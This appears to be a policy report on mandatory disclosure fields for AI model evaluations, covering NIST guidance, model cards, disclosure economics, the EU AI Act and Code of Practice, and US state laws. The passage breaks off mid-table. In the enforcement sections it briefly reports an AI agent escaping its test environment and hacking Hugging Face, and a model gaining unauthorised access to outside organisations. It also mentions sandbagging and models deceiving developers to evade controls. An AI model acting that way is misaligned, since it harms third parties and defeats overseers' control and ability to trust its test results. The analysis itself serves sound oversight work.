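# Mandatory minimum disclosure fields for AI models: design choices and trade-offs

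## What is a mandatory disclosure field, and why would a regulator require one?

A mandatory disclosure field is a defined item of information that a law requires every covered AI developer to report, such as the exact version of a model it tested. Many developers already issue a model report, often called a model card or system card, for each model. Without a rule, the developer chooses what goes into it. A mandatory field removes part of that choice because the regulator specifies what fact to report and in what form. The European Union's AI Act relies on such fields, while American state laws leave more of the contents to the developer.

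Much of the vocabulary comes from standards work. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a field as an entry "characterizing a defined aspect of the documented product or service". Each field is designated as required, conditionally required, recommended or optional. To conform to the standard, a document must fill in every required field but may leave out recommended or optional ones. A conditionally required field must be filled in only when a stated condition holds. For example, a developer must give a model's retirement date only if it has planned one. The minimum set consists of the fields that every covered developer must fill in. A profile adds to the general template to adapt it to one sector, risk level or jurisdiction. Under the NIST draft, a profile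 may change a field from optional to required but may never make a field's designation less strict.

The draft is voluntary, so "required" means only that a developer who skips the field cannot claim to follow the standard. Its basic template for models requires just one of eight top-level fields, the information that identifies the model. Evaluation is optional in that template and only recommended in the more detailed default profile.

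An evaluation tests what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. A benchmark is an evaluation with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a fixed scoring method. An expert who spends a week trying to talk a model into giving dangerous advice is running an evaluation but not a benchmark. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts to draw out a model's best performance. A model with one attempt and no tools may fail a task that the same model solves with fifty attempts and a code interpreter, so readers can learn little from a disclosed score without knowing what elicitation the testers used.

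### One field in full

The field "exact model version tested" needs explaining because a developer typically saves many versions during training, tests some of them, adds safety training, attaches filters, releases the result under a product name and later changes the system offered under that name. A published score could come from any of these stages. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting scheme for AI evaluations, therefore includes a question about whether the reported results came from a different version than the one released.

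A regulator has to settle seven things to get a usable answer. The wording below is illustrative and doesn't come from any existing rule. It uses two terms from EU law and practice. A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. A downstream provider is a company that builds another developer's model into a product.

| Part of the specification | Illustrative wording |
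|---|---|
| Definition | The saved model weights under test, plus the system prompt, tools and safety filters active during the test |
| Format | A unique identifier; a yes or no to "Is this the released version?"; if no, a list of the differences |
| Trigger | Release of a general-purpose AI model, for each evaluation that the developer publishes or relies on in deciding to release |
| Recipient | The regulator receives the whole entry; the public and downstream providers receive the identifier and the yes or no |
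| Deadline | The day of release |
| Update duty | A new entry within 30 days of any change to the model behind the same product name; old entries stay available |
| Rule for blanks | No empty cells: the developer enters "not known", "not applicable" or "withheld", with a reason |

The definition is the hardest of these to get right. Amironesei and Dunietz count only a model's architecture and parameters as the model. They leave out filters that screen its output because they found no principled way to include some surrounding components and not others. This keeps the identifier simple, but two tests of identical weights, one with the filters on and one with them off, could give opposite results under the same identifier. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that results from before or after the developer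 adds safeguards can each mislead when reported alone. The definition in the table is longer for these reasons.

A regulator also has to choose the identifier's format. A developer's own version label takes no extra work, but the developer can reuse it after changing the model. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, changes whenever the file does, but outsiders can check it only if they have the file. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, proposes that registries issue the identifiers, modelled on the codes that already identify companies in finance. A system would then have the same code everywhere, while each jurisdiction decided which measurements to require. The NIST draft's default profiles require a formal version identifier for datasets that outsiders can access but only recommend one for models.

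Under the update duty, a developer may correct its report several times while the model stays the same. The report therefore needs its own version number, which the NIST draft requires.

Under the NIST draft, a developer can leave a recommended field blank and still truthfully attest conformity (an attestation is a signed statement, by an officer or an outside party, that information is accurate or has been reviewed). A reader then cannot tell whether the developer had nothing to report or chose to withhold information. Requiring developers to write "not known" instead of leaving a blank adds one line and removes that doubt, provided they answer honestly.

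### How model cards became the usual format

The model card began as a response to bias. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) pointed to cases such as commercial face recognition systems that failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a Black graduate student at MIT. People had learned of such errors only after companies put the systems into use. Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed publishing a one- to two-page record with each released model, showing its performance by group and by combinations of groups. Their template has nine sections, including basic details, intended use, metrics, evaluation data, ethical considerations and caveats. It includes a prompt for the model's version, so that users can match known bugs to the right version and compare models.

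"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposed a format intended to let buyers compare models if the practice became standard. Developers could adapt the suggested sections and did not have to reveal proprietary training techniques. Both features probably helped the format spread and made comparison harder.

The use of model cards spread. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 cards, lists tools that support the format, including a card-writing application and guidebook from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and a collection of examples from Google. The analysis found that model cards had a moderate effect on downloads, which suggests that writing one brings a developer a modest commercial return.

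By 2024, documents with the same name and origin differed widely in what they disclosed. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), compared several. Meta's card for its LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, with 67% from one collection of web pages and 4.5% from the code site GitHub. For its successor, Llama 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. In its technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, the hardware and how it built the dataset. The BigScience project, by contrast, published a detailed account of the training data for its model BLOOMZ.

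NTIA concluded that standard, regular disclosure is more useful for accountability than non-standard disclosure made at the discloser's discretion. Its main reason is that readers of non-standard disclosures cannot "distinguish obfuscation from unknowns". If a developer writes at length about architecture but says little about testing, the reason may be something about the system or a decision by the developer's executives, and readers cannot tell which from the document. NTIA relied on a handful of reports and comments from the public, and its examples mostly concern training data. The same reasoning applies to evaluations, since a missing test result is at least as ambiguous as a missing data source.

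### Would good developers disclose anyway?

A respectable economic argument, which economists call unravelling, holds that nobody needs such a rule. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) traces it to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who published it independently in 1981.

Suppose five developers have models that would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a safety test that everyone accepts. If all five stay silent, buyers assume each model scores the average, 50, so the developer with 90 gains by publishing. The average of the remaining four is 40, so the developer with 70 publishes too. That lowers the average to 30, and the developer with 50 publishes. The average is then 20, so the developer with 30 publishes as well. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and buyers can infer its score from that.

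The proof in Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, is short. A salesman holds data x about a product of unknown quality θ. He may withhold data but may not misstate it, and he makes a report r(x). Since he could always have shown everything, he will choose another report only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x.

Averaged over all the values x might take, both sides equal E[θ], because a rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average. If one quantity is never larger than another and their averages are equal, the two must coincide. So the buyer reaches the same estimate as under full disclosure, and a mandate would not change it.

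Actual markets often don't behave this way. Dranove and Jin (2010), in their review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, treat the lack of unravelling as something for theory to explain. Hotz and Xiao note that in 1976 American car dealers lobbied successfully to remove federal inspection and disclosure rules for used cars. Firms would be unlikely to spend money fighting a redundant rule. The unravelling argument depends on assumptions, none of which fits AI evaluations well.

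The argument that sellers will disclose voluntarily assumes that buyers can easily verify what they are told. In Milgrom's model, the salesman cannot lie because a product demonstration would expose a false claim or advertising law would punish it. This roughly holds for a released model's score on a public benchmark, since anyone with access can rerun the test. But much safety testing involves unreleased versions, secret questions, or models with their safeguards switched off, and outsiders cannot rerun those tests.

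It also needs readers who notice when information has been left out. Milgrom states that his buyer can, in effect, verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggests, but does not explore, a model in which nobody can check how many pieces of data the salesman holds. That is the normal case for AI, where outsiders do not know how many evaluations a developer ran. In a simple disclosure game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders revealed favourable information and held back the rest. Even when receivers knew that information was missing, many were not sceptical enough about it, at least without repeated feedback.

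Milgrom analysed a related problem, in which a buyer can take in only k facts out of a larger number. In equilibrium, the seller reports the k most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that everything left out is no better than the worst fact shown, so he is not exactly fooled, but he still learns less than he could have. A launch announcement with ten good scores fits this description well. A mandatory minimum set fixes the list in advance, so the seller no longer picks which k facts the buyer sees, and any omission leaves a visible gap. A general appeal to openness cannot do this. This is probably the best economic argument for mandatory fields, though it does not apply to tests that are not on the list.

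Finally, unravelling needs a shared measure of quality. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes firms that stay quiet because they are unsure what their audience prefers. A high score on a virology test may please a drug company and alarm a biosecurity official, so a developer cannot be sure how publishing it will be received. Bowen and colleagues found that leading developers' safety evaluations lack standard methods, which also makes the scores unreliable as a shared measure. Hotz and Xiao show that differing tastes can stop unravelling even when disclosure is free and credible. In their model, two firms sell products that differ in kind as well as quality. Revealing quality can make the products closer substitutes, which increases price competition and lowers both firms' profits. A firm with an excellent product may therefore prefer silence too, so buyers cannot infer from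 silence that a product is poor.

No single developer has enough reason, either, to make its disclosures comparable with those of its rivals. A developer that reports in a strict common format bears the whole cost of doing so, but the format is of little use until rivals adopt it, and most of the benefit then goes to buyers, researchers, regulators and the rivals themselves. Part of this is a coordination problem that a voluntary standard could solve, and Amironesei and Dunietz report strong industry interest in standardising documentation to save time and effort. But a voluntary standard is much less likely to attract developers with poor results.

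### Three purposes, different fields

A regulator may require a field to inform buyers, to give its own staff the information they need, or to make developers test more rigorously. The field "exact model version tested" serves all three purposes, but most fields don't. If the drafters don't choose between these purposes, the list will tend to be too long for buyers and lack the detail regulators need.

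Buyers need a few facts they can act on: whether the tested version is the one on sale, how it performs on tasks like theirs, and where it is known to fail. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how much information helps. Over ten rounds, participants could do a task themselves, such as spotting deceptive hotel reviews, or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, some of them poor. Showing only each system's accuracy score, and hiding the quality of its data, improved people's choices enough to offset a doubling in the number of poor systems. In a separate condition, where poor systems were common, participants saw both facts. They avoided the poor systems but still underused the good ones, delegating only about 58% of predictions to systems that were right 90% of the time and losing around 20% compared with full delegation. However, the experiment guaranteed that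 the scores were honest, which a real buyer cannot assume.

Open-ended questions serve buyers poorly. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), which examines the fact sheets that vendors write for public-sector customers, advises local governments not to rely on them for rigorous technical evaluation. It also hypothesizes that the warning applies to any regime, including a mandatory one, that asks AI companies open-ended questions.

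Regulators can use far more detail, and some of it should not be public. They need to know how hard testers tried to elicit dangerous abilities and how the model behaved before safeguards were added. Bowen and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of results from before and after safeguards are added to approved government bodies, with a lower minimum for public reports. Buyers have little use for the pre-safeguard results, but an official deciding whether to restrict access to a model needs them badly because safeguards can fail.

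The last purpose is to change how the developer itself works, even if no outsider reads the disclosure. To state which version it tested, a company must keep records that tie each result to a saved model, and somebody has to notice if those records are missing. Amironesei and Dunietz observe that staff often behave differently when they expect documentation to make their decisions visible, and that writing down what the tests cover can reveal cases nobody has tested. They have no experiment to support this, but it is plausible. This purpose calls for fields about the developer's conduct: which evaluations it ran but did not report, what result it had decided in advance would delay release, and who reviewed the findings.

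Such fields are also the easiest to fill with boilerplate. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) discusses "safetywashing", in which an organisation looks safe by publishing information or meeting formal metrics that do little for actual safety. A field that says "Describe your review process" invites this. It is harder to answer "List every evaluation you completed on this version and did not publish" with statements of good intentions, and a developer who omits one has made a false statement that a regulator can later try to prove false.

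## What must developers report under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose AI models to keep a technical file for regulators and give a shorter set of facts to downstream providers, though it exempts some free and open-source models from both duties. Every developer must publish a summary of the data used to train its model. Developers must also document their evaluations in detail if their models pose systemic risk, meaning they are among the most capable models and their misuse or failure could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then.

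The Act covers these requirements briefly. Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook drafted by independent experts for the Commission and published in July 2025. Its transparency chapter includes a form for the technical documentation and the information developers must give downstream providers. Its safety and security chapter provides for a separate Model Report for models with systemic risk.

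### Article 53 and its two annexes

Article 53 requires developers to draw up technical documentation of a model, "including its training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" (Better Regulation's copy of the text). According to the Code's *Transparency Chapter* (Future of Life Institute's copy), free and open-source models that meet certain conditions are exempt from this duty and from the duty to inform downstream providers, unless they pose systemic risk. Developers that are not exempt must keep the documentation and provide it on request to national authorities or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The documentation must contain "at a minimum" the items in Annex XI.

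The Future of Life Institute's copy of *Annex XI* has two sections. Section 1 applies to every developer that must keep the file, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". It covers the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policies, release date, distribution, architecture, number of parameters, types of input and output, and licence. It also covers how to integrate the model, how and why the developer trained it as it did, the data, the computing resources and the energy used. Section 1 includes information about the data used for testing, but only Section 2, which applies to models with systemic risk, includes evaluation results.

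The article requires evaluation results from every developer that must keep the file, but the annex doesn't list them for ordinary models. Because the annex is only a minimum, all these developers probably have to give the AI Office their results in some form. No rule specifies the form, however, so the developer of a smaller model could plausibly comply with a paragraph and a few scores.

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists what downstream providers must receive. It repeats much of the general description and adds practical details, such as how the model interacts with outside software and how much text it accepts at once. It has no item on evaluation either, so a company choosing a model for its product has no explicit right to any test scores.

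The Code partly fills this gap. Its transparency chapter lets a downstream provider request additional information it needs to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. The developer must normally answer within 14 days, subject to trade secret protections. A downstream provider that thinks a developer has broken the rules can complain to the Commission through its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), which opened in July.

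### The Model Documentation Form

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* combines Section 1 of Annex XI with Annex XII in about three dozen entries. Companies that sign the Code's transparency chapter must document everything the form lists, but they may use a different layout.

| Heading | What the developer enters |
|---|---|
| General information | Legal name, model identifier, evidence of authenticity, release dates, any earlier models it builds on |
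| Model properties | Architecture, design, types and maximum sizes of inputs and outputs, number of parameters |
| Distribution and licences | Channels, level of access, licence, any data or code released with the model |
| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended or prohibited uses, suitable systems, required hardware and software |
| Training process | Main stages of training, reasons for key design choices |
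| Data | Type, origin, quantity, selection and cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias |
| Computing resources | Training time, amount of computation, method of measurement |
| Energy | Energy used in training, computation needed to run a stated task, methods of measurement |

Some of the definitions are very exact. The developer must give the AI Office the number of parameters "with at least two significant figures, e.g. 7.3*10^10 parameters", while other recipients get only a range. It must state training time in both calendar days and hardware days, for instance 400,000 days on one named type of Nvidia chip. If a computing supplier withholds the information needed to estimate energy use, the developer may enter "N/A" but should state what kind of information is missing. This resembles the rule for blanks in the model field in the previous section.

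The entry for authenticity requires the developer to supply evidence, where available, such as "a secure hash if binaries are distributed, or the URL endpoint" for a model offered as a service. Unlike a hash, a URL doesn't identify a particular file, and a company can replace the model behind it without changing the address. Many of the leading models are available only as services, so the weaker evidence applies to them.

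Nearly half the entries require a description in prose. The recommended lengths range from 20 words for the architecture to 400 for the training process, with about 200 for the "decision rationale", which explains the developer's key design choices. Even if two developers answer these entries honestly, a reader may be unable to compare their answers. The entries that require precise answers are mostly those for size, data quantity, computation and energy.

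The Form has no entry for evaluation results, so a developer could complete it without disclosing any. The developer gives the size of its testing dataset and lists any evaluation code it has released. There is also an entry for a "benchmarked" amount of computation, but this is the amount used to run the model, not a test result.

This is partly because the transparency chapter leaves Section 2 of Annex XI to the safety and security chapter. But the Act itself also favours physical quantities. *Article 53* lets the Commission set measurement methods "with a view to allowing for comparable and verifiable documentation", and specifically mentions computing resources and energy. A regulator can define a floating point operation once and expect the definition to last, which would be much harder for a score that depends on prompts, tools and the number of attempts. Still, the same article lets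 the Commission amend both annexes as technology develops, so it could add evaluation fields without a new Act.

### The public summary of training data

The training-data summary is the only substantial document that every developer must publish. Developers must use the AI Office's template for the summary, but they can replace the Form with their own layout. According to the Commission's announcement, republished by the Maltese data protection authority as *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers*, the summary gives an overview of a model's training data, lists the main data collections and explains other sources. One aim is to help copyright holders exercise their rights. The template also defines categories of data, such as web crawling, user data and synthetic data, and the Form reuses these definitions.

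Compliance was poor in the first year. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that by August 2026 many developers had published only cursory information or none. The AI Office had no enforcement powers that year, so the poor compliance is weak evidence against the template itself, but it suggests a fixed format achieves little if nobody can penalise developers for ignoring it.

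### Evaluations and the Model Report

For models with systemic risk, Annex XI requires the developer to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the results. The developer should use public evaluation protocols and tools where they exist, and other methods where they don't. The description must include the evaluation criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe adversarial testing by its own staff or outsiders, changes made to the model through alignment and fine-tuning, and the architecture of the wider system. The annex does not mention the version tested, elicitation, the number of attempts or statistical uncertainty.

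The Code requires far more. Under its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the market. The report covers at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Most of the evaluation items come from Measure 7.3.

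| Subject | What the developer must supply | What it decides for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Results | All evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks | Which results are relevant |
| Method | How it ran the evaluations, the tests and tasks involved, how it scored them | Format and level of detail |
| Elicitation | How it elicited the model | Which settings to state |
| Comparisons | How scores compare with human baselines where applicable, across model versions and across test settings | Which baselines and versions to use |
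| Samples | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks | Which evaluations are relevant |
| Safeguards | A comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited | Whether to express risk as a number or a category |
| Testers | The access and resources given to internal teams and outside evaluators | How to describe them |
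| Outside evaluation | Available reports and the reasons for choosing the evaluator, or a justification for having none | Confidentiality terms agreed with the evaluator |
| Decision | Why the risks are acceptable, and under what foreseeable conditions they would stop being so | The criteria for acceptable risk |

The requirement for random samples comes closest of these to a proper field, because it specifies a number, a unit and a selection method. It also makes it harder to show only flattering transcripts. But if a model behaves dangerously in 1% of test runs, the required five samples have only about a 5% chance of including such a run (1 − 0.99⁵). The AI Office would need about 300 samples for a 95% chance. It can request more than five, but it would first have to suspect that five were not enough.

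The Code's comparison of safeguards is close to what Bowen and colleagues proposed, which was to report results from before and after a developer adds its safeguards. But the Code requires signatories to compare estimated risks, and they may express an estimate as a word such as "moderate", so two companies could use the same word and mean quite different things.

The chapter does set high standards for the tests. Developers must be as skilled at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and must minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms, known as sandbagging. Evaluation teams need adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter gives at least 20 business days as a suitable testing period for most methods. Outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is no riskier than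 an earlier model that has already passed the process or the developer searched early and found no one qualified.

These rules mainly govern conduct, and only some have a matching item in the Model Report. The chapter's glossary includes sample sizes, statistical significance, repeated runs and checks that test questions did not leak into the training data as examples of how a developer may show that a test is sound. The chapter doesn't list them as facts to report for every evaluation, so a company could leave most of them out of its report and still argue that its tests were rigorous.

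In the Model Report, the developer must describe the versions on the market and compare scores across versions, but no item requires an identifier for the exact version behind each result. The chapter defines "model" as the relevant version or versions, "as the context requires". The Form includes an identifier but no results.

The Form is mostly precise and the Model Report mostly narrative, although much of the Form is prose and the Model Report has a few firm requirements. There is a decent case for using narrative in the Model Report. The Code requires open-ended testing as well as benchmarks, and its examples of evaluation methods include attempts to break the model and studies of how much it helps people carry out a harmful task. No single set of fields would suit all of these. Fixed fields could also go out of date quickly, which is presumably why the drafters tied so many duties to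 the "state of the art". But these reasons apply much more to findings than to basic facts about a test. Every evaluation has a version under test, a date and some number of attempts, and the Code could have required these in a fixed format without restricting how anyone tests.

Another gap is in the timing. A signatory may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. It must still send an interim report without delay, but that report only has to contain the company's reasons for proceeding and any information about material changes in the wider risk landscape, not the evaluation results in Measure 7.3. A powerful model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the regulator receives the results behind the decision to release it.

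After release, the developer must update the report when something seriously undermines the report's case that the risks are acceptable, such as a serious incident or new tools that make the model more capable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. The developer must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed.

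To cover Section 2 of Annex XI, the Code also requires signatories to keep a detailed description of their evaluations for ten years and provide it on request. But the summary they publish has only high-level descriptions of their results and safeguards, and they must publish it only to the extent that this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

### What signing the Code changes

Companies don't have to sign the Code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it meets the Act, and companies that decline don't get the same legal certainty, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). But the Code's objectives, which AGORA reproduces in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), include the caveat that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". A company that doesn't sign must meet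 the same legal duties and "demonstrate compliance through other means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

Most of the large Western developers signed the code. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which commits it to the Model Report but not the Form. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba is listed.

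Meta refused to sign the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He is right at least that the Code's list of evaluation details is longer than the Act's. Annex XI doesn't mention five random samples, human baselines or the resources given to testers. The drafters could reply that a "detailed description" of evaluation strategies and results means little without such facts. Until a court or the Commission settles what the annex requires, a company that hasn't signed the Code can defend a less detailed account of its tests than signatories have promised.

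### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce developers' duties on 2 August 2026, a year after those duties took effect. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for its own evaluations, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act that took effect shortly before, did not postpone the rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), it delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in sensitive areas like employment, to December 2027 and August 2028. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written while the law was still being negotiated, also found that the proposed delay did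 not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

The European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the main disclosure power, and its text as of 27 July 2026 marks no change from the Omnibus. The Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires, or any additional information it needs to assess compliance, including facts that have no field in the Form. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and must mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

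The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies also had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, and the Commission contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary.

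The Commission put more pressure on developers in the autumn, after incidents involving AI agents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, as Cornelißen reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October Virkkunen described requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. These are probably the August requests, since the subjects match so closely. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these cases.

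The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Both had signed the Code and so owed the office Model Reports on their most advanced models. The press accounts don't identify the documents, but if they included those reports, the narrative format did not give the regulator what it needed in its first serious use. Formal requests can fill such gaps one company at a time, but the answers will be hard to compare unless the office asks every developer the same precisely worded questions.

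## What do American laws and other countries require?

No American law prescribes a form for reporting AI evaluations. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and New York and Illinois will require nearly the same from January 2027. All three states mostly let developers decide what the summaries contain. Congress has passed no general disclosure law for AI models, and the White House wants a light federal standard to replace the state laws. South Korea's rules are about as loose as California's. China sets exact numbers for some safety tests but publishes almost none of what companies file.

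### California's transparency report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, meaning those that take the most computation to train, and puts extra duties on developers with large revenues. A developer must publish a transparency report on its website by the time it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists seven facts that every frontier developer must include:

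- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the types of output it produces
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could write down all seven facts in ten minutes, and most of them would appear on a product page anyway. The list leaves out the model's name and version, and none of the facts is about testing.

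A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else it did to follow its own safety framework. The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from human control. The definition has no direct counterpart to harmful manipulation, the fourth risk in the EU's Code. Developers also do not have to report anything about bias, accuracy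 or ordinary reliability, which are what most buyers would want to know about.

The four summaries depend on the safety framework, which the developer writes itself. The developer must publish the framework and describe how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased model weights. The act sets no thresholds and specifies no tests. Since the summaries cover only the assessments carried out under the framework, a company whose framework calls for two evaluations has fewer to report than a rival whose framework calls for twenty. The developer also explains in the framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so it partly controls when it must report as well as what the report covers.

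### Two reports that would both comply

If two companies release similar models and run the same test for dangerous biological knowledge, SB 53 requires each to summarise "the results of those assessments".

Company A publishes one paragraph reporting that it assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under its framework, that the model did not reach the company's threshold for any of them, and that two outside organisations took part in the testing.

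Company B publishes twelve pages. It identifies the saved version it tested and reports that the model answered 38% of the questions correctly in one attempt without tools, and 61% with ten attempts and a search engine. Human experts scored 40%. The company had decided beforehand that a score of 65% would delay the release. Outside testers had nine days with a version that had no safeguards. The company also lists two planned tests it dropped for lack of time.

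Both documents contain a summary of results, and the act sets no minimum length or level of detail that would rule out the short one. Company B's readers can see that its model came within four points of the threshold. Company A's model might have scored the same, but readers can't tell from its paragraph.

SB 53 settles some of the seven parts of a field, illustrated earlier with "exact model version tested", for evaluation results. It specifies when a developer must report, by what deadline and to whom. A substantial modification requires a new report, and a developer that redacts something must describe what kind of information it removed and why. But the act doesn't define a result or specify a format for one. The legislature called in its findings for "Mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting by frontier developers", but the act makes reports mandatory while doing little to standardise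 them. A developer may put the information in its ordinary system card, and the act only encourages it to follow industry best practice.

This looseness has a serious defence. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, starts from the dilemma that a government that acts early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responded by letting the companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own practices and disclose the evidence, so that later rules can be based on it. That is a good reason not to write a list of tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to accept Company A's paragraph, which provides very little of the evidence the law is meant to gather. The report treats how detailed safety frameworks should be as a choice California still has to make, so the state may yet expect more.

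### The first year of SB 53

The largest developers could keep using their system cards, so their newer documents are the frameworks. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by leaving out safeguards that the framework required for such a model. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if the model could also work on its own over long periods, though it acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous. Critics could make the accusation only because they had two published documents to compare, which counts in the law's favour. But the disputed wording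 was OpenAI's own, and the company could change it as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

A bigger case followed the break-in at Hugging Face by an OpenAI agent, an incident that also drew the attention of the EU's AI Office. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued, on grounds much broader than an incomplete transparency report. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) likewise describes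 a complaint about deceptive safety claims and dangerous development.

SB 53's reporting duties don't cover this kind of accident well. Developers must produce a transparency report when they make a model available to others, so an escape during internal testing doesn't trigger one. They must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these are confidential. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) similarly concludes that, under American law as a whole, a company that finds alarming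 behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the behaviour leads to something like a data breach or a loss to investors.

By January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish its first annual report, which will contain anonymised totals about incidents. SB 53 doesn't assign any agency to compare the transparency reports.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, was rather different from California's law until Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that brought it closer (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amending bill, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats California's seven facts and four summaries almost word for word. So does the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures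 Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, and they differ mostly in what each state adds.

| Item | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
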